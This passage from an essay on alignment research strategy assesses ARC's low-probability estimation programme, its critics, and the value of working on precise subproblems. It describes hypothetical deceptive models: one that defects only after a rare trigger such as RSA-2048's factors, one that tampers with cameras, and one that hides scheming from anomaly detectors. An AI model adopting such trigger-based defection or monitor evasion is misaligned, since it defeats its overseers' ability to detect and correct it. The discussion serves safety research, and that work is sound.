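The counterexample doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues count the result as only slight evidence against it. But they think spending roughly one person-year on the conjecture was a strategic mistake, mainly because they should have expected that AI systems would soon be able to settle such a formal problem. They have since put more effort into conceptual work.

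### What ARC says is missing

Michael Winer, an ARC researcher, set out the whole plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself. Developers would watch a model train, record the structure that training adds, use it to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. The results on random networks supply part of the estimator. Most of the rest is missing:

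- *Trained networks.* ARC has no non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to find structure and use it.
- *Real data.* ARC has spent very little time on inputs that come from actual users instead of a bell curve.
- *A target.* Someone has to define mathematically which behaviour is good, and Winer considers this the most neglected part.
- *Anomaly detection.* Nobody has turned the idea of "the normal reason" into a precise conjecture, and Winer can't say how it would work.

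The 2022 plan centred on anomaly detection, which ARC has mostly put aside while it works on explaining why models perform well at all. Winer now lists anomaly detection as optional.

Winer has the beginning of an answer for real data. Developers have to measure how often people ask for help with homework, because nobody can calculate it from a network's weights. Although ARC wants to avoid sampling, Winer argues that developers can sample the data as long as they analyse the model mechanistically. His reason is that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world's data in this way.

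He also explains why it isn't enough to divide a network into simple parts. Someone who checked the neurons one at a time could wrongly declare the network safe, because a single neuron can't be deceptive and deception would lie in how the neurons work together. The parts of an analysis must therefore be simple and also unable to combine in this way. ARC tries to ensure this by writing its estimates as sums of terms that there is no reason to think are correlated. Suppose an estimate has 10,000 terms, each too high or too low by 1. The total is typically wrong by about 100 if the errors are independent, but by 10,000 if they all go in the same direction.

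Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that any analysis of a finished network could be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be *obfuscated*, meaning its code is scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from it beyond what the program does when run. In the worst case, a dangerous model's weights could be scrambled like this, and inspecting them would be no better than testing the model. ARC's answer is to watch training and record each structure as it forms, before it can be hidden. ARC would need access from the start of training, so a company that builds on an old base model might have to train a new one.

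### Matolcsi's three obstacles

David Matolcsi worked on the theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of it. He then published three criticisms and noted that he had never fully understood Christiano's view.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of American history, so an explanation of the model has to treat this pattern as a brute fact about its data. But if any regularity can be treated as a brute fact, then so can "the model behaves well when asked to", which could conceal deception. Matolcsi didn't see where to draw the line. He also worried that the search would waste effort on connections the model hasn't learned. For example, it might derive falling apples and the Moon's orbit from a single law of gravity when the model had learned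 them as separate facts.

Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC's plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept brute facts only about the data, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" takes very few parameters to state, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. If a detail is too unimportant to explain, the estimator works it out by running for longer. This is a real answer to the question of where to draw the line, but Christiano acknowledges that it makes the plan look a lot more ambitious, and ARC has not yet explained even trained networks that do pure computation.

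Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that a detector would raise false alarms about anything new. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI builds its own swarm and saves the diamond. The diamond is on camera because it is still there, but not for the usual reason. ARC agreed that this could happen and proposed a more specific test, based on the idea that half-finished tampering looks incoherent. If we delete half the actions of an AI that honestly guards the diamond, the cameras may show an empty vault, but they will all show the same thing. If we do the same to an AI that tampers with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond and another may not.

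Matolcsi thought this was clever, but found a case where it fails. If the robber is tampering with the cameras and the AI is defending them, deleting half of the AI's actions leaves half the cameras undefended, which makes the honest AI look guilty. ARC had no solution to this. He also pointed out that when a scheming model finally betrays people, it may be acting for the same reason as always, to gain power.

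Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) starts with a model that behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, they occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. If they always occur together, they do so in 2 of 10,000 prompts, which is 25 million times as often. The correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so nobody can find it by studying the model. ARC replied that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's own knowledge. That seems reasonable for a model planning to wait for a signal, because it needs some idea of how likely the signal is. It helps much less with a model that goes wrong by accident, and Matolcsi never worked out a precise definition of "what the model knows".

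A planning model could also choose to misbehave only after a signal that no test would include. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048. Those factors have an astronomically small probability of appearing in any test inputs that developers can construct today, so training the model to reduce the estimated risk would hardly affect its plan. ARC acknowledged this problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

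Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan will work at about zero, though he thought the research might produce some useful technique. Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, guesses that it has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but sees less than a 50 percent chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He still considers the work worthwhile because he thinks there is a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and few people are preparing an alternative. In his rough example, ARC's next few years of work lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He also says that if ARC is going to fail, it may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

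### Applying the three checks to ARC's programme

The known failures of alignment disappear one by one as the problem gets simpler. In the vault, a reporter that says what people would believe closely resembles a model that flatters them. The rare-catastrophe version assumes a reliable detector, which rules out this failure but not a model that waits for a decisive chance. A random network has neither failure. The remaining question, which also arises for dangerous models, is how often a network produces an output that nobody has seen. This problem is far more limited than the low-stakes setting, in which people still have to judge an AI's work.

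A plainly unsafe system can also satisfy the matching sampling principle, because the principle is about the estimate, not the model. The estimate itself can be useless too. Suppose a catastrophe has a small probability p on every context. The variance is almost exactly p, and an estimator that always answers "zero" has a squared error of p², which meets the bound whenever p is less than about ε². With a budget of three million runs, "zero" therefore meets the bound for the catastrophe that happens once in 10¹⁸ inputs. ARC expects its estimators to do far better than the principle requires when a network has a lot of structure, as in the example of the three conditions. But this is a hope, and the evidence for it on rare events comes mostly from random networks.

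ARC has a specific plan for removing its main assumption. It intends to start with an estimator for the random network that exists before training, then adapt it at each training step. The conjecture about depth and width predicts how the error should grow in one respect, but there is no similar prediction for how it grows as training proceeds. The little evidence so far is discouraging. Ordinary training slightly outperformed ARC's method on the imitation task, and ARC could not fully explain a trained model with 432 parameters.

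## The case for and against working on precise subproblems first

Christiano gave a general defence of subproblems when he proposed the low-stakes setting. He argued that solving a good subproblem is progress. If a researcher gets stuck on it, they would probably have got stuck on the whole problem anyway, and they at least have something easier to work on. He also thought that people facing a problem as large as alignment easily drop every idea because it doesn't handle everything at once, and that a subproblem gives them a reason to stay with an idea for longer.

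His argument depends on four premises:

1. The subproblem is no harder than the whole problem.
2. Solving it is progress on the whole problem.
3. Anyone who gets stuck on it would have got stuck on the whole problem.
4. Researchers can take up the remainder later.

The first premise is certain when the subproblem is a special case, because any method that solves the whole problem also solves every special case of it. But researchers make subproblems in other ways too, and these can require more than the whole problem does. Turner made this complaint about trying to write an objective that no amount of optimisation could exploit. A formal version of a problem can even be impossible to solve when the original isn't. ARC's researchers spent about a person-year on an exact conjecture that is very likely false, though the vaguer principle behind it may still be true.

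The second premise fails if the solution depends on the added assumption. Suppose the shopkeeper finds that reviewing her assistant's work every evening keeps him honest. If the reviews work because they reveal most of what he does wrong, they should still help somewhat after she gives him the keys to the safe. But they will be useless then if they work only because he can't do much damage in a day. His record could look equally good in both cases, so she has to know why the reviews work before she can count them as progress on the larger problem.

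A solution like this can still produce useful techniques. LQG control relied on an exact model, but its Riccati equations later became central to robust control. The essay *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* proposes asking whether a line of research is likely to lead to better ones, separately from whether it is useful now. LQG does well by that standard in hindsight, but the standard is harder to apply in advance, and the essay concedes that people may not answer the question accurately.

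The third premise doesn't always hold for people looking for solutions. If the whole problem has a solution, so does the special case, but someone can miss the easier solution and find the harder one. The mathematician George Pólya called this the inventor's paradox. Suppose we want to prove that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is always less than 2, by adding one term at a time. Knowing that the sum is below 2 so far doesn't guarantee that it will stay there after the next term. But the method works if we try to prove the stronger claim that the sum never exceeds 2 − 1/n. The next term adds 1/(n + 1)² to the sum, while the bound rises by 1/n − 1/(n + 1), which is always slightly more. Researchers who hope for a general theory of how minds acquire goals are betting that alignment is a bit like this.

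The fourth premise has the least support. Christiano had no formulation of the other half of alignment, handling catastrophes, and until someone can state it, nobody can tell how much of the difficulty it contains. *Giving AIs safe motivations* expresses more confidence in its own division of the problem. Its author can see how solving each part "would add up to solving the whole", which is what the premise needs. But in H-infinity control, the estimation and control parts can each have a solution when the whole problem has none, and engineers know when this happens only because of a theorem.

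Somebody also has to want to work on the rest of the problem. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a discouraging example in *What just happened?* (2026). Christiano, Irving and Leike all worked on *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. They justified it as a first step towards scalable oversight. Ngo thinks the next step more or less never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and neither went far. This seems a little harsh, since researchers elsewhere continued to develop debate, but such research did not spread through the whole industry as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

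### Work for outside specialists

Another argument for precise problems is that people from outside the field can help with them. A complexity theorist can't do much with the goal of making AI systems do what people intend, but can find a mistake in a theorem about debate, as Chen, Li and Xun did. UK AISI's research agenda relies on outsiders contributing in this way. One reader of Christiano's proposal liked the low-stakes setting partly because people could work on it without much context.

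The drawback is that someone who doesn't know the whole problem can't tell whether a subproblem represents it accurately. A theorist working to reduce the computation that debate requires has no particular reason to notice that a model might withhold its best arguments on purpose. People who understand the larger argument therefore have to check each problem statement before the specialists begin and review the results afterward. There are far fewer of these people than complexity theorists, so recruiting more specialists speeds up solving the subproblems much more than checking them.

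### Wentworth's argument from selection

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thinks the field has come to favour easy problems over ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends a few months on debate and gets some toy results. He feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he has produced something, but it is very hard to measure how much his work matters.

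To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 researchers start on a problem like Alice's and 100 on one like Bob's. If 80 percent of the remaining researchers in the first group and 20 percent in the second give up each year, then after three years about one person is still working on Alice's problem and 51 are working on Bob's. This could happen even if nobody believed Bob's problem was more important, and Wentworth acknowledges that it would also happen if Bob's problem were more important. The popularity of tractable problems is therefore poor evidence of whether they are valuable.

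Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, using the example of Carol, who is also studying how to find out what a model knows. She notices that tampering with the sensors could make a failure undetectable, and briefly wonders whether she could do without accurate sensor feedback altogether. She sees nowhere to start, so within seconds she turns back to something easier and then finds a justification. She may say that the problem is impossible without an added assumption, or that the easier version will be useful progress. Wentworth thinks it hardly matters which justification she gives, because if someone argues her out of one she will find another.

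Christiano worries that people give up too easily on partial solutions, while Wentworth worries that they give up too easily on the core of the problem. ARC's history could illustrate either view. Its researchers moved from studying the diamond in the vault to studying networks that contain no knowledge, which looks very much like what Carol does. But they gave a reason for each simplification, and Christiano still has in mind a way back to the original problem. Good reasons and excuses for simplifying both make the problem easier, so an outsider has to examine the reasoning itself to tell them apart.

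Wentworth mostly takes it as given that the field is looking in the wrong place, and refers doubters to other writings, including Soares's post on the hard bits of alignment. He says that answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages. That is a reasonable way to limit an essay, but it leaves him explaining how a field could go wrong without showing that alignment research has.

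Wentworth's choice of examples is also debatable. He says Bob has made no progress on any probable bottleneck, but researchers discovered obfuscated arguments through work on debate. That was a real advance if Leike is right that the hard part is judging work that people can't evaluate, though if Soares is right, Bob may well have wasted his time. The example mainly convinces readers who already share Wentworth's account of the hard part.

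One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. A month on a problem with a 10 percent chance of progress can be worth more than a month on a problem ten times as important with a 0.1 percent chance. This reasoning works if the two results have separate value, but it can be wrong if a good outcome needs both. Suppose researchers have independent chances of 50 percent of solving the easy part in time and 1 percent of solving the hard part. Raising the first chance to 90 percent improves the overall chance by 0.4 percentage points, while raising the second to 5 percent improves it by 2 points. Tractability is still a good reason to choose a problem, but researchers have to weigh it against how much the rest of the solution would be worth without the part they are leaving out.

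Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that in alignment the poor work also gets the most attention. Gao thought this had once been true of AI research as a whole. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws when it came out, yet both turned out to matter more than most fashionable work. Gao's argument is a good reply to the claim that a field with the wrong fashions can't succeed. It is less reassuring for Alice, since the researchers who produced those results had an employer willing to pay for them.

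Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc into a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blames student clubs in the effective altruism movement for bringing in fairly ordinary science undergraduates. He thinks broad technical knowledge helps because people usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already know how to do. Like AISI, he wants outside specialists, but he would give them the whole problem and let them look for a way in, rather than give them one that somebody has already prepared. The reviewer who defended tractability said that Wentworth was wrong about several checkable facts, including the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

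### Wei Dai's argument from deployment

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, has a different worry, which applies even to subproblems that researchers solve completely. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), he calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and so are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed while the problem remains unsolved. If they don't recognise or understand a problem, he calls it *illegible*, and they may well allow the AI to be deployed anyway.

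Suppose a company will release a powerful system once its leaders know of no unsolved problems. They know of one problem, which will take ten years to solve, but not of another, which will take eight. Researchers will then solve both before the release. If extra effort solves the known problem in five years, the company will release the system three years before researchers solve the other. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

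An exact problem with a checkable solution is easy to report as solved, so precise subproblems seem especially open to this danger. A company could tell a minister that it had a proof, and the minister might not ask what it covered, just as customers might not ask what a company means when it calls their data "private". But a problem can be exact without being legible. Few ministers, for example, could say what makes an argument stable in prover–estimator debate. Formal work can also expose hidden problems, as Carey did when he showed what one wrong sign does to the off-switch game. Dai's argument therefore supports using exact models to find difficulties more than using them to announce solutions.

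Dai himself replies on Christiano's behalf that solving a less legible problem can require solving a legible one first. Researchers may have to learn to align current models before they can learn to oversee much more capable ones. Dai would want to examine how strong this dependence is, and asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

A reader of Dai's post doubted that leaders would hold back over problems they can see. The reader noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's model, Grok, began calling itself "MechaHitler". This objection affects both halves of Dai's argument. If leaders deploy systems regardless, solving a visible problem makes the deployed system safer without bringing deployment forward. Making a hidden problem visible doesn't delay deployment either, though it could still attract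 researchers to the problem. Leaders will probably delay a product over some problems and not others, so the value of solving a problem would depend on which kind it is.

Another reader worried less about timing than about side effects, and thought that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse. The reader's main example was training on human feedback. It can remove rudeness, which everybody notices, but it can also reward a model for seeming more helpful than it is.

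In a follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai concludes that it might be more effective to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. They would then know not to proceed just because the known problems had been solved. This is good advice, but it gives them no way to tell when they should proceed.

### Ngo's objection to the pragmatic turn

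Ngo argues that alignment researchers came to justify their projects by their expected effects on the world, and that this made it too easy to justify whatever they already wanted to do. He calls the result "pragmatic alignment". For example, safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic argued that they needed more capable language models to study alignment, and then helped build them.

His main evidence is the history of training on human feedback. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter one that had learned only from examples. The method made models far more useful, and all three companies adopted it. Ngo says he was among those who went along, and he isn't confident that faster progress in AI has been bad for the world. He objects to trusting people with great power when they keep producing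 the opposite of what they set out to do.

Much of this concerns large engineering projects and has little to do with theorems about off switches, which did not improve any chatbots. But Ngo also criticises one of the precise proposals that preceded those projects. Christiano's *iterated amplification* combines many AI systems that imitate a person, each doing a small and presumably safe piece of a task, into a more capable system. Ngo agrees with Yudkowsky that this hides the hard part in the interactions between the pieces. A sealed bid in Goldwasser and Micali's encryption fails in a similar way, because the auction is unfair even though each bit is secret.

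Ngo grants that debate is the only approach to scalable oversight with substantial theory behind it. Nothing he has seen in that theory strikes him as a significant insight, though cross-examination comes closest. He says he hasn't yet tried to evaluate the results from complexity theory, so his judgement of them is only a first impression.

He isn't against simplifying problems. He contrasts the pragmatic approach with the question that Soares said guided his institute's research in 2015: what would people still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler? Soares's diamond problem comes from this kind of question. Christiano and Soares both simplify alignment, but Christiano looks for a version that somebody can solve, while Soares looks for the simplest version that nobody can. Soares's version is more likely to contain the hard part but much less likely to produce a result within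 a few months, which is the same difficulty Alice faced.

Ngo would have researchers aim for deep scientific understanding instead of "alignment research". He advises people to choose projects as if many others would make the same choice, which favours questions that reward long investigation over ones that look useful at the margin. The critical response *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* objects that new ways of thinking rarely displace old ones without testable results. Physicists had the Michelson–Morley experiment, which looked for the Earth's motion through the aether and didn't find it. On this view, alignment researchers needed experiments before most machine learning researchers would listen to them. If so, Ngo's alternative also needs precise subproblems, because they help a deeper theory win acceptance.

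A reader who agreed with much of Ngo's account described how hard his advice is to follow. In early 2023 the reader's research group discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down intermediate steps. The group published nothing about these ideas and continued with its theoretical work. It got no credit for holding back, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. This supports Wentworth's model of selection in an unexpected way, because the tractable work the group passed up was on capabilities.

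### When AI systems solve the precise problems

All these arguments took shape when people had to solve the subproblems. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems could often solve them faster. On September 21, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an early-October catalogue of such results, lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science alone, across 73 papers.

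On October 18 one of OpenAI's models proved the *local smoothing conjecture*, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had stated in 1991. Waves can focus very sharply for an instant. According to the conjecture, such focusing can't last, so its average over a stretch of time is much milder than its worst moment. The local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture that any set containing a line segment of length 1 in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume.

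Mathematicians had been approaching these conjectures through special cases. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 explained in *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) that the three-dimensional result didn't extend directly to four or more dimensions. The model introduced a new auxiliary equation, proved the stronger conjecture in every dimension at once, and had a version in Lean the next day.

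This is some evidence against Christiano's third premise, because anyone stuck on the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions could have solved it by proving a much more general result. It isn't strong evidence about people, who had also been stuck on the general conjecture for 35 years. But it suggests that the best order for tackling a set of problems depends on who is tackling them, and that an AI system may not need the special cases that people use as steps.

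A model solving a formal problem can check each step of its proof in Lean with almost no effort. Checking whether the problem was posed correctly is harder, because no experiment would settle whether the formal statement captures what people mean by alignment.

There is a good case that this makes it more valuable to pose problems well. If a system can answer an exact question in days, the scarce skill is choosing the question. Researchers can also find mistakes in a formalisation sooner. Specialists saw most clearly what the official Navier–Stokes problem had left out when they had a finished solution to study. Alignment researchers could now learn in this way every few weeks instead of once in a career. ARC's researchers drew roughly this lesson after an AI system refuted their conjecture.

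The opposing argument is that with an AI system's help, Bob can produce a theorem every week, while Alice still has nothing to show because she still can't see what to ask. Funders already inclined to reward visible results will now see many more from Bob. Dai's concern also becomes more pressing, because AI systems would solve legible problems quickly and leave the illegible ones unsolved. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, Dai discusses whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind their competence in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, the gap between the problems they can solve and the problems they can pose will grow.

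Both effects seem likely for as long as solving problems gets easier more quickly than posing them does. The biggest change is in how much we can infer from a solved subproblem. When a theorem took a specialist two years to prove, the decision to spend that long on it was weak evidence that the question was worth asking, which we don't get when the proof takes an afternoon.

The argument from recruitment loses some of its force too. It relied on specialists being able to solve a problem without understanding where it came from, which is now the part of the job that AI systems do best. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new proofs as a form of "raw research data" and says that the company has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The equivalent job in alignment would be to work out whether a proved statement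 bears on the safety of a real system. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains why this is easy to get wrong. A mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean produces no warning, so a specialist can catch it only by knowing what the conjecture was meant to express.

### Evidence that would decide between the sides

Wentworth's account of selection is fairly easy to test. Somebody could follow a few hundred researchers from their first project and record who left which problem and why, including whether people like Alice had run out of ideas or just out of money. His claim that the surviving work doesn't matter would be harder to test. In the discussion of his post, he suggested asking whether a result will still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and much else has changed. People can ask this in hindsight. If the safety arguments for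 AI systems in 2030 use no theorems about debate, low stakes or off switches, that will count heavily in his favour.

Experiments could test Christiano's second premise directly. Researchers could develop a training method in a simulated low-stakes setting, then add one high-stakes decision and see how the method performs. If performance gets worse only gradually as the stakes rise, the method doesn't depend entirely on the low-stakes assumption. The experiments would be most informative if they included models deliberately given a hidden goal, because a well-behaved model might do well with any method.

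Dai's argument depends on whether companies regularly delay releases over a known problem and go ahead soon after somebody fixes it. If they do, solving visible problems brings deployment forward. If they release systems with known problems anyway, solving those problems mostly makes the systems safer. Companies rarely publish their reasons for delaying a product, so outsiders would need access to internal records to find out which they do.

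Some researchers now doubt that much of the problem remains. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he expects current strategies to be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment makes no further progress. If they are right, what the precise subproblems leave out matters much less. Several more years of well-behaved models would persuade many people that they are, but not those who expect Soares's sharp left turn.

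The effect of AI progress depends on whether AI systems learn to criticise problems as well as solve them. Researchers could test this by giving a model a formal statement known to omit something important, as the 2002 analysis of SSH did, and asking what is missing. The test statements would have to be unpublished, since a model may have read about the famous ones. If models can reliably find omissions that a statement's authors missed, they will also make it easier for people like Alice to pose problems.
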